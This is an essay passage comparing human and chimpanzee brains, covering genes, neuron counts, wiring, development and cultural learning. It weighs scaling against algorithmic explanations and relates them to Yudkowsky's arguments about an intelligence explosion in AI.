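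Many researchers also believed that the human version had spread rapidly within the last 200,000 years. When selection spreads a mutation quickly, the surrounding DNA spreads with it and leaves unusually little variation, a pattern called a selective sweep. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues studied a larger and more diverse set of people, found no evidence of a recent sweep, and traced the earlier signal to the make-up of the original sample. Selection could still have favoured the changes much earlier, since the traces of a sweep fade. But according to *FOXP2*, a 2013 review, one of the two changes also evolved in some bats and carnivores, so that change cannot explain human speech by itself.

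The protein TKTL1 differs by one amino acid between nearly all living people and Neanderthals. In 2022 Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version greatly increased neuron production in organoids and animals, and proposed that it had helped enlarge the frontal lobe. A published comment soon pointed out that some living people carry the older version. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (2025), Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues searched the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about half a million volunteers, and found 62 carriers.

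In brain scans of five unrelated carriers, the thickness and surface area of the frontal lobes fell mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 people without the variant. Of nine men whose only copy was the older version, four had a college or university degree. These samples are tiny and volunteers aren't typical of the population, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But an effect as large as the one in the organoids should have been visible, unless the brain compensates later in development. Molz and colleagues conclude that results from organoids and animals don't transfer directly to adults, which is a reason for caution about ARHGAP11B as well.

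They also checked 37 places in the genome where all modern humans were thought to differ from Neanderthals, and found that some living people had the older DNA letter at 17 of them. Lists of changes that every human shares tend to shrink as researchers sequence more people.

### Shared cells and small effects

If human thought depended on new machinery, that machinery might show up as new types of brain cell. Song and colleagues review surveys that sorted individual cells by the genes they use. A few types appear only in primates, but mice and humans share most types, in broadly similar proportions. The differences are mainly within the shared types, where researchers have found thousands of genes with a human-specific pattern of activity. Some of these genes build synapses, and the affected cells include oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres.

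Human and ape organoids also differ in thousands of molecular ways. One of these differences, in the activity of a gene called ZEB2, alters the shape and number of progenitors. But most differences in gene activity probably have no effect, just as most differences in DNA don't, so the number of differences is a poor measure of how much of the design changed. Because the cell types are shared, human abilities are unlikely to depend on a large set of new parts.

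The human-specific changes are compatible with a new learning rule. Synapses grow stronger or weaker in response to activity, and their proteins determine how much, how fast and for how long. Changing the amounts of a few of these proteins could alter that response without adding a gene or a cell type. In a survey of cell types, the change would look like any other difference in synapse gene expression.

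Some candidate changes affect how genes are regulated in neurons. Active neurons switch on a gene called FOS, whose protein controls other genes that reshape the cell. Song and colleagues report that the DNA through which FOS works differs substantially between human and chimpanzee neurons. Fused cells that contain both genomes help separate causes from consequences. The two sets of genes share the same chemical surroundings, so any difference in their activity must come from nearby DNA. Song, Carter and colleagues (2025) used such cells in *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation* and identified a change in the regulation of POU3F2, a gene that affects many synapse genes and how neurons fire.

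Current methods would probably miss many changes that affect learning. Mice lack some features of the human brain, and a gene may function differently in mice than in people. Organoids have no body and no behaviour to observe. Most large screens have tested only whether a piece of DNA acts as an enhancer or affects how fast cells multiply. Most known human-specific changes would therefore affect growth even if changes to learning were just as common.

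Many useful changes may also be too weak to detect one at a time. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (2026) identifies several hundred regions that differ between species in a single type of progenitor, and many probably have small effects. Similarly, in ancient DNA from Europe covering the last 10,000 years, no single site associated with cognitive traits shows strong selection, but researchers detect a signal when they add up many sites. If the older changes that separate humans from chimpanzees are like this, the important difference could consist of thousands of slight adjustments, with no single insight for an engineer to copy.

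## Do a larger brain and a longer childhood explain the difference?

The simplest interpretation of these genetic findings is that humans run roughly the same learning algorithm as chimpanzees, but on more neurons and for more years before the brain matures. Good evidence supports this scaling hypothesis. A human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and it stays immature far longer than a chimpanzee's. But nobody has shown that more neurons and more time are enough to explain the difference. Some human brain connections have changed by much more than growth alone would predict, and animals with more neurons are not reliably more capable.

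### Counting neurons

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams. But across mammals, brain weight is a poor guide to ability. Cows have brains about as heavy as chimpanzees', and elephants have brains two to three times as heavy as ours. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel suspected that brains of equal weight could contain very different numbers of neurons. The textbook figure for humans was 100 billion, but none of the senior neuroscientists she and a colleague surveyed in 2007 could name its original source.

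Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in a sample and working out the total. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.55 in rodents, but only about 1.06 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain would be 35 times heavier and a primate brain 11 times heavier. A rodent brain of human weight would have 12 billion neurons, and a typical primate brain of that weight would have 93 billion. Her team counted 86 billion in human brains.

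Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, introduced this result to readers concerned with AI in its interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014).

The match is looser for separate parts of the brain. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, while the primate rule predicts 25 billion. That is a shortfall of more than a third, though Herculano-Houzel calls it slightly below expectations. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons against a predicted 61 billion. The human cortex, at least, has no surplus of neurons that would need a special explanation.

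The neuron totals for apes are predictions from brain size. Herculano-Houzel, in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), gives 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, so humans have about three times as many as chimpanzees.

A threefold increase in neurons doesn't always have dramatic results. By the same rules, gorillas have three times as many neurons as baboons, but they have not developed anything like human technology. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump once a brain passes some threshold, because neurons work in combination. That may be right, but she has no measurements of ability to test it against.

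Cell counts also can't show how the cells learn, because two brains with identical counts could follow different rules for strengthening synapses. The counts are evidence that humans don't have an unusual number of neurons.

### Uneven growth

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and self-control. According to the review *The prefrontal cortex*, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated in the early twentieth century that it makes up 29 percent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that the prefrontal cortex grows faster than the cortex as a whole when mammal brains get bigger, so a larger share in humans is consistent with the scaling hypothesis. Researchers disagree about whether the human share is larger than brain size alone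 would predict.

*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region has about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*. They found that, relative to areas that handle vision and movement, the prefrontal cortex is larger in great apes than the trend in other primates predicts, and larger still in humans.

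Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex and what they compare its size with. Smaers and colleagues object that earlier studies counted only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves. The prefrontal cortex extends further back in humans than in other primates, so this boundary leaves out more of it in humans. But their result weakens when they compare the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the cortex. The human excess in grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies, is then only borderline significant in their main dataset (p = 0.061). It remains clear in Brodmann's old measurements (p = 0.007), but these cover just nine species.

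The human prefrontal cortex probably grew mostly because the whole brain grew, even if its share of the cortex also increased. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (2018) reports that the prefrontal share of cortical grey matter is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. If total grey matter grew fourfold, the larger share would mean that prefrontal grey matter grew about fivefold. Smaers and colleagues trace a large part of the prefrontal expansion to the origin of the great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago, so chimpanzees inherited it too.

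The difference is bigger in white matter, the insulated fibres that connect brain regions. The prefrontal share of white matter is 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, so connections may have changed more than the amount of cortex did.

The largest known difference in connections is outside the prefrontal cortex, in the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* reports this from a comparison of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The main cause of the difference is the arcuate fascicle, a bundle of fibres that links language areas at the front and side of the brain. Its branch to the middle temporal gyrus helps people put words and phrases together, and most researchers thought that only humans had this branch.

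Better scans have since found that branch in chimpanzees. For *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos, in up to 46 times as much detail as earlier work. Software that estimates likely fibre paths found the branch in all 20 animals, while a stricter, hand-guided method found it in eight. The middle branch was weak in chimpanzees, and on the left side of the brain the older branch to the upper temporal area was about 14 times as strong. In humans the middle branch was about six times as strong as the upper one, so the ratio between the two differs roughly ninetyfold between the species. The exact ratio is unreliable, because these strengths come from simulated paths rather than counts of real fibres.

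Becker and colleagues conclude that evolution strengthened an existing connection, which is consistent with the genetic evidence of adjusted settings and no new parts. Simply enlarging a chimpanzee brain would not shift the balance between two branches ninetyfold. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* reports that areas 44 and 45, which are central to speech, are more than six times as large on the left side in humans as in chimpanzees. Uniform growth would not produce that difference either. A learning algorithm includes the network's architecture, so this rewiring counts as a change to the algorithm. The human brain is therefore not just an enlarged chimpanzee brain, and a modest change in wiring may have made language possible.

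Some of the difference may come from upbringing. The middle branch is stronger on the left in nearly all humans. Becker and colleagues found the same in eight of the nine zoo chimpanzees they could classify, but in only two of the six wild ones. The groups are too small for a statistical test. Still, if living among people can shift the connection in a chimpanzee, growing up with language might strengthen it in a child.

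### A slower brain

Synapses seem to form earlier in chimpanzees than in humans, on a schedule closer to that of macaques. Smaers and colleagues cite evidence that genes involved in building synapses are most active at about five years in the human prefrontal cortex, compared with a few months in chimpanzees. Myelination, the wrapping of nerve fibres in fatty insulation that speeds up signals, is complete by sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues well into the twenties in humans.

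Young brains form more synapses than they keep, and experience affects which ones survive. If synapse formation peaks later, a child can gather more experience before the brain prunes the surplus. Human children also depend on others for longer. Chimpanzees find most of their own food after weaning, at around five, while people in foraging societies usually eat more than they produce until their late teens.

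Multiplying neurons by years gives a crude measure of how much a brain can learn before it matures. If myelination ends at about 10 years in chimpanzees and 25 in humans, a human brain has three times the neurons for two and a half times as long, or about 7.5 times as many neuron-years. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because adults keep learning and a year of infancy isn't equivalent to a year of adolescence. If the scaling hypothesis is right, an increase of less than tenfold accounts for the difference between chimpanzee and human abilities.

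The timing evidence is incomplete because nobody has shown that slower maturation makes a primate learn more. Larger brains generally take longer to build, so some of the delay may be a side effect of size. Slowing the development of an ape's brain would be a direct test, but it would be very difficult, and justifying it ethically would be even harder.

### Why brains grew slowly

Yudkowsky objects to the scaling hypothesis because he thinks evolution could have enlarged the ape-sized brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans that walked upright, in much less time than it took to produce us.

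He is right about the speed. Suppose that brain size has a standard deviation of 10 percent of the average, that half of that variation is heritable, and that in each generation the individuals who breed have brains 0.1 percent larger than average. Average brain size then rises by 0.05 percent per generation and quadruples in under 3,000 generations. About 250,000 generations were available, so something must have held growth back for most of that time.

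Yudkowsky argues from economics that better algorithms made bigger brains worth the energy they use. A body can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else, and selection should shift energy among these uses until an extra calorie brings the same benefit everywhere. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is of little use, the species should evolve a smaller brain and save the energy, as a household with well-lit rooms spends less on lighting when it gets more efficient bulbs.

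Human ancestors' brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers from this that better algorithms made each increase in brain size more useful, and that further thinking continued to bring benefits. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it.

This inference shows that larger brains became worth having, but not that better algorithms were the reason. Food might have become easier to get, or the same amount of thinking might have become more valuable, for example because tools gave clever individuals more to work with or because their rivals were getting cleverer. Either change would make brains grow even if the learning algorithm stayed the same.

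Herculano-Houzel thinks that energy was the main constraint on brain size. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), she found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates. Every billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs around 516, a quarter of the body's total. A modern human brain has about 60 billion more neurons than an orangutan-sized one, which requires another 360 kilocalories a day. Apes already spend much of the day feeding and may not be able to find that much more food. On this view, gorillas used their food to grow large bodies and had none to spare for larger brains.

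Cooking might have removed the limit, because cooked food gives more energy and takes less time to eat. But the dates don't fit very well. From the volume of fossil skulls, the chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* estimates 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 50 to 60 billion for most early species of *Homo*, and 62 billion for *Homo erectus*. It also repeats a proposal that cooking allowed the number of neurons to nearly double between *Homo erectus* and modern humans, although its own figures show a rise of about 40 percent, from 62 to 86 billion. The bigger increase came with early *Homo*, long before the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire. Better food from other sources, such as meat, could have made that earlier increase possible, but so could better algorithms.

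Babies with big heads are also dangerous to deliver, and a child who needs feeding for many years limits how many others a mother can raise. Yudkowsky accepts that difficult births would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. He doubts that humans are right at the limit, since many people with unusually large heads are born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. His point is reasonable for recent evolution, but these disadvantages could still have slowed the evolution of larger brains over the preceding millions of years.

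Yudkowsky himself writes that human brains look like "scaled-up chimpanzee brains", which he attributes to evolution having had little time to build new machinery. The lack of time also limits how much the algorithm could have improved, so his view requires a few small changes with very large effects. Such changes may exist, but the slow growth of the brain isn't evidence for them in particular.

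It may also be impossible to say what percentage of human ability came from brain size and what percentage from better algorithms. Yudkowsky points out that extra brain tissue and better algorithms make each other more useful, so their effects may have multiplied. Similarly, an invention that makes everything 1 percent more efficient is well worth paying a million dollars for if a company is worth a billion, but not if it is worth ten million.

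One of his conclusions holds on either account. Our ancestors' brains grew fourfold from ape size to ours, which counts against the claim some people make that every gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing hardware.

### Elephants, whales and small human brains

Comparing animals with similar numbers of neurons but different abilities should help separate the two hypotheses. In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. About 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, and at most 6 billion were in the cortex.

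Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The human advantage*, attributes human ability to having the most neurons in the cortex. This is a sensible revision, since much of reasoning and language depends on the cortex. But she chose the cortical count after the prediction about total neurons had failed for the elephant, so the elephant isn't independent evidence for it.

Whales could provide a better test. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants, and 12 to 16 billion for humans. Herculano-Houzel cites an older estimate with a much smaller gap, about 11 billion for the false killer whale and 11.5 billion for humans, but she distrusts it because it treats a few sampled areas as typical of the whole cortex. If whales come that close, having many cortical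 neurons isn't enough for human-like ability. But whales have no hands and can't light fires, so their lack of technology doesn't prove that they learn poorly. A supporter of scaling could also say that whale neurons are organised less effectively, but that would mean architecture matters as well as size.

Neanderthals provide only a weak test of whether brain size explains the difference. Their estimated neuron counts fall within the modern human range, so size can't explain any mental difference between them and us. But researchers still argue about whether there was much difference, and Neanderthals shared most of our evolution since the split from chimpanzees, including any early improvement in the learning algorithm. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from the Indonesian island of Flores, is a more interesting case because its brain was about 400 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's,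 and excavators found its remains in a cave along with stone tools. If it made the tools, some abilities beyond those of wild chimpanzees don't require a large brain.

Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at around 0.3, so it statistically accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. Yudkowsky warns that childhood nutrition or disease could affect both brain size and IQ, and notes that John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average. Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation within families. She also warns against applying a rule about species to individuals. In her preliminary data on rats of the same age, those with larger brains didn't have more neurons.

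The number of cortical neurons varies widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three sets of counts in which the highest was about double the lowest or more. The lowest count was 7.2 billion. If the cortex holds 20 to 25 percent of the neurons in a chimpanzee's brain, as is typical of mammals, a chimpanzee has between 5.6 and 7 billion cortical neurons. Some people may therefore have hardly more cortical neurons than an average chimpanzee, and presumably they could talk. Part of the variation could be counting error, and the chimpanzee figure is an estimate based on another estimate. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of neurons alone produces human abilities.

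A more direct test would compare the learning rules of human and chimpanzee neurons. Researchers already grow both under identical conditions and compare their shape and firing. They could also stimulate the cells in the same patterns and measure how the synapses change. If human and chimpanzee synapses responded alike once they had matured, that would support the scaling hypothesis, while a consistent difference would suggest a new rule. The test could miss a change in architecture, because neurons in a dish lack the wiring of a whole brain.

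### What scaling would mean for AI

If a larger brain and a longer childhood explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the genetic change could still have been tiny. Tripling the number of neurons takes fewer than two extra rounds of doubling among the cells that produce them, and a short edit to regulatory DNA can alter how often those cells divide. The genetic-difference argument would then be right that the learning algorithm changed little, but an AI developer with an ape-level system would need more computation and more data rather than a new insight.

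That step need not be slow, because a company can buy four times as many computer chips far more quickly than evolution can enlarge a brain. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system could begin an intelligence explosion simply because someone ran it on vastly more hardware, though he sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is. Outsiders would probably have more warning than if the cause were a sudden insight, because large hardware purchases are hard to hide and developers can test smaller versions of a system first.

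A longer childhood gives a brain more time to learn, but the available data also limits what it learns. A young chimpanzee with an extra decade of childhood would spend it learning from other chimpanzees.

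## How much of the human advantage comes from culture?

Most of the difference in ability between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer comes from knowledge that other people worked out earlier. But chimpanzees raised in human homes, with much of that knowledge around them, don't develop an engineer's abilities, so culture can't be the whole explanation. Individual humans must differ from apes in some way that lets them take in what others know and add to it. Researchers disagree about how large that difference is, and about whether AI developers could get a similar gain by reproducing it.

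People who argue from the genetic difference are comparing a civilisation with an animal. People have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but the engineers who got them there relied on mathematics, metallurgy and record-keeping that took thousands of years to develop. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how capable people fare without the right knowledge. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate a local fern without preparing it in the way that removes its toxin.

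A person with no teachers would do even worse. The few known children who grew up in isolation had little or no language. Most had also suffered severe neglect, so we can't separate the effects of lacking culture from those of other harm.

Henrich argues that culture also changed our genes. Once a group has fire, traps and recipes worth learning, selection favours bigger brains and better memory for other people's techniques. Better learners then keep and improve more techniques. This loop is hard to start, because a big brain uses a lot of energy and brings little benefit while there is little to learn. Henrich suggests that living on the ground got human ancestors past this point. It freed their hands for tools, and the danger from predators pushed them into larger groups. He admits this part is speculative. If he is right, culture caused some of the human-specific changes to the brain,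 and those changes adapted people more to learning from each other than to solving problems alone.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues call their version of this view the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*: humans evolved special skills for communicating with other people, understanding them and learning from them, and children use these skills to acquire the rest of their abilities. The main alternative is that bigger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, toddlers should be about level with apes at dealing with objects and far ahead at dealing with people, whereas if the alternative is right, they should be ahead at both.

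*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school. Some tasks involved tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or reaching for something with a stick. Others involved following a person's gaze, understanding a pointing finger or copying a solution the tester had just demonstrated.

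| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The totals match the cultural intelligence hypothesis very well, but much of the gap in social scores between children and chimpanzees comes from one task, social learning. The score for that task is based on only three trials, yet it makes up a third of the social total. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

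Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but their results differed on individual tasks. Chimpanzees were three times as likely to use the stick successfully, while children did better on three tasks that required working out a cause before acting, such as using a noise to locate the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow for another explanation, that humans are better at reasoning about hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts.

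Toddlers who match ten-year-old chimpanzees will keep improving for many years, so equal scores at age two and a half can't establish that adult humans have an ape's general intelligence plus some social skills. The tasks may also be too basic to detect important differences. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on similar tests, despite having far smaller brains.

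The tests may also have favoured the children, as de Waal, Boesch and Horner argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008). Children sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while apes sat alone behind a barrier and were tested by a human. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences would have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too. They said that only the tester's species could explain why apes did badly on the social tasks in particular, and that the one experiment comparing human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. The children were also shyer than the apes around unfamiliar people and objects. Herrmann's team added that apes do learn from others, but often reach the goal in their own way where a child would copy the method.

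The difference in upbringing is harder to dismiss. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while most apes in such studies had not. They reanalysed an earlier pointing experiment in which two apes had grown up among humans. Those two did about as well as the children, but the published average combined them with apes without that experience. Tomasello and Call (2008) defend comparisons between apes and children, but they too cite evidence that human-raised apes have more skills than wild ones.

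Herrmann's results are therefore good evidence that ordinary toddlers learn from people much more readily than ordinary sanctuary apes do, but weaker evidence that this difference is inborn.

### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Cumulative culture requires learners to build on what others already know, so copying one solution from a tester doesn't count. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested for cumulative culture with a three-stage puzzle box in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Sliding a door gave access to a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

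After 30 hours with the box, 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four others had reached the second. The team then trained a chimpanzee in each of four other groups to complete all three stages, but their groupmates did little better. The capuchins had 53 hours, and none reached the last stage. Groups of three- and four-year-old children had only two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children reached it.

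The children worked on the box together. They gave each other instructions 23 times, handed over a sticker they had won 215 times, and copied each other's actions. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instructions or stickers from others, or had mostly copied what they saw. Of the eight who didn't complete the first stage, seven had done none of this copying and received no help. Chimpanzees and capuchins never gave a reward away, and chimpanzee mothers took more food from their young than their young took from them.

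Dean and colleagues conclude that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity. But all their children worked in groups, so it was unclear how a child would do alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for 20 minutes each, with nobody to copy. Some still reached the final stage.

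If some children working alone can do in 20 minutes what groups of chimpanzees mostly failed to do in 30 hours, part of the difference must lie in the individuals. That difference needn't be inborn, because most children have years of practice with doors, buttons and dials. But experiments with the box can't show how humans acquire skills that no individual could invent. Science and technology depend on this kind of cumulative culture. Reindl and colleagues note that some researchers use "cumulative culture" more loosely, for any tradition that improves as learners pass it on.

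Many researchers used to think that only humans could learn from others what they couldn't work out by themselves. Two experiments published in March 2024 count against this. In the first, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed food (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). To operate it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut.

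None of the chimpanzees worked out how to operate the machine in three months, though both groups once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts inside. The team then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned to operate it. Rachel, one of the 14, succeeded after watching nine times, while Renate watched 406 times and never learned.

The second experiment found something similar in bumblebees, whose brains have roughly a million neurons. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, over 12 or 24 days, and never opened one. Bees wouldn't push the blue tab without a reward, so the team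 put a temporary one under it to train demonstrators. Yet 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

Neither experiment proves that no individual could have invented the skill, since one might have done so in a longer trial. Other skills don't spread even with help. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* (2023) reports that four chimpanzees, a very small sample, failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools after humans demonstrated how. Apes also seem to do little teaching. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025), adults mostly just tolerate young apes that watch them.

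Victoria Horner, who had also criticised the toddler experiment, said in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other and may teach. She thought cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, if it exists at all, but that Dean's results don't prove chimpanzees lack it completely. If chimpanzees have most of the ingredients, the human advantage may come from copying more reliably.

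### Why slightly better copying could matter so much

Copying a skill slightly more accurately can make it survive much longer. Using a mathematical model, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland found in 2012 that accurate transmission mattered more for the growth of culture than how often individuals came up with new ideas.

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose each generation passes a skill to the next with probability *p*. Counting the inventor's own, the expected number of generations that have the skill is

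1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

If each generation succeeds in copying a skill 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts 10 generations on average. At 95 percent it lasts 20, and at 99 percent it lasts 100. The small improvement from 90 to 95 percent doubles how long the skill lasts because it halves the rate of loss.

The same calculation can produce a threshold. Suppose each generation with a skill has a 7 percent chance of developing a new skill from it. At 90 percent reliability, each skill leads to an average of 0.7 others before it disappears, so the stock of skills eventually dies out. At 95 percent, each skill leads to an average of 1.4 others, and the stock grows. In the tenth round, the expected number of new skills descended from the first one is about 29 at 95 percent reliability and 0.03 at 90 percent. The threshold is where the chance of losing a skill equals the chance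 of building on it.

Copying can also become more reliable without any change to the brain. If each generation has one pupil with a 50 percent chance of learning a skill, the skill lasts two generations on average. With four such pupils learning independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent, and the skill lasts 16 generations on average. Larger groups or a longer childhood could therefore push a species past the threshold.

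This model supports one part of the genetic-difference argument. A minor genetic change, such as one that made children slightly keener to copy adults, could have had enormous consequences. But they would have been enormous mostly because the change took humans past the threshold, and an AI system already past it wouldn't gain as much from a similar change.

### What individuals contribute

If culture were enough, a chimpanzee raised in a human family would end up much like a human child. Researchers have tried this many times. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* reports that such apes can understand spoken or signed language and communicate with symbols. In *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development*, a chimpanzee named Panpanzee and a bonobo named Panbanisha learned to communicate with their caregivers through gestures, sounds and lexigrams (abstract symbols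 that stand for words).

Human-raised apes also pay more attention to people than mother-raised apes do, according to *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes*, and some imitate human actions without reward. Upbringing matters even in less unusual settings. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports significant differences in cooperation between two groups of nursery-raised chimpanzees and attributes much of the variation in apes' social skills to early experience.

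So upbringing accounts for some of the apparent difference between species. But no ape raised among humans has learned to converse like a five-year-old or to do algebra. These apes have access to much of the same culture as human children but take in far less of it.

Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new language after growing up with almost none to learn from. Until the late 1970s, most of them lived with hearing families, had little contact with each other and communicated through gestures invented at home. Then new schools in Managua brought many of them together. Teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children combined their gestures into a shared system, with no existing sign language to copy. Younger children who arrived later developed it into Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has its own grammar. Chimpanzees have always lived in groups, but no group is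 known to have developed anything similar.

The deaf children who created a sign language in Managua needed each other to do it. A deaf child alone in a hearing family invents signs but not a full language, and the children who arrived later in Managua signed in a more structured way than the first group had. The ability to create a grammar seems to belong to individual children, but it produces a language only in a community, over several years. Most human abilities probably also depend on both the individual and the community, so no single percentage can describe how much of the human advantage comes from culture. It is more useful to ask whether further gains of the same kind are possible.

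### Has the big gain already happened?

If most of the human advantage came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, a step that can be taken only once, better algorithms might never raise AI systems as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues for and against this objection in turn.

The objection starts from the fact that there are far more humans than chimpanzees, and that humans share knowledge far better. The more of the Moon landing we attribute to population and writing, the less we can attribute to larger brains and better algorithms. Yudkowsky compares this to an investment portfolio with a known total return, where the more the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have earned.

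One answer is that writing is of little use without intelligent readers. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if brain implants could transfer skills between them. The objector can accept this and still point out that no single person discovered how to use electricity. Speech and writing let thinking build up across people and centuries. If no further inventions of that kind are possible, the gain from them can't be repeated.

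Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, with most of the possible gain still ahead. People pass on knowledge slowly and incompletely, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills.

However, the first 1 percent of the ability to share knowledge could matter more than the other 99. Yudkowsky describes a case in which a thousand individuals who share a little knowledge outcompete a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share perfectly can't outcompete a hundred million who share a little. He suggests in reply that if the first ability to share knowledge had brought most of the benefit, the printing press should have added little, but the gains that followed it seem to have been much larger than those from speech or writing.

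The printing press is only moderately good evidence, because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after Gutenberg and had many other causes. The formula for a skill's survival also gives Yudkowsky some support, because it puts no upper limit on a skill's expected life. Raising the reliability of copying from 99 to 99.9 percent extends that life from 100 generations to 1,000. But many skills go out of date long before that, so the extra reliability may help much less than it seems.

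Another version of the objection is that humans can grasp ideas chimpanzees apparently can't, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind that gets this far can understand anything. The idea comes from computer science, where any computer that meets a fairly low standard can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this version much weaker. Someone who couldn't understand linear algebra could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, given unlimited time and paper, and still not understand linear algebra.

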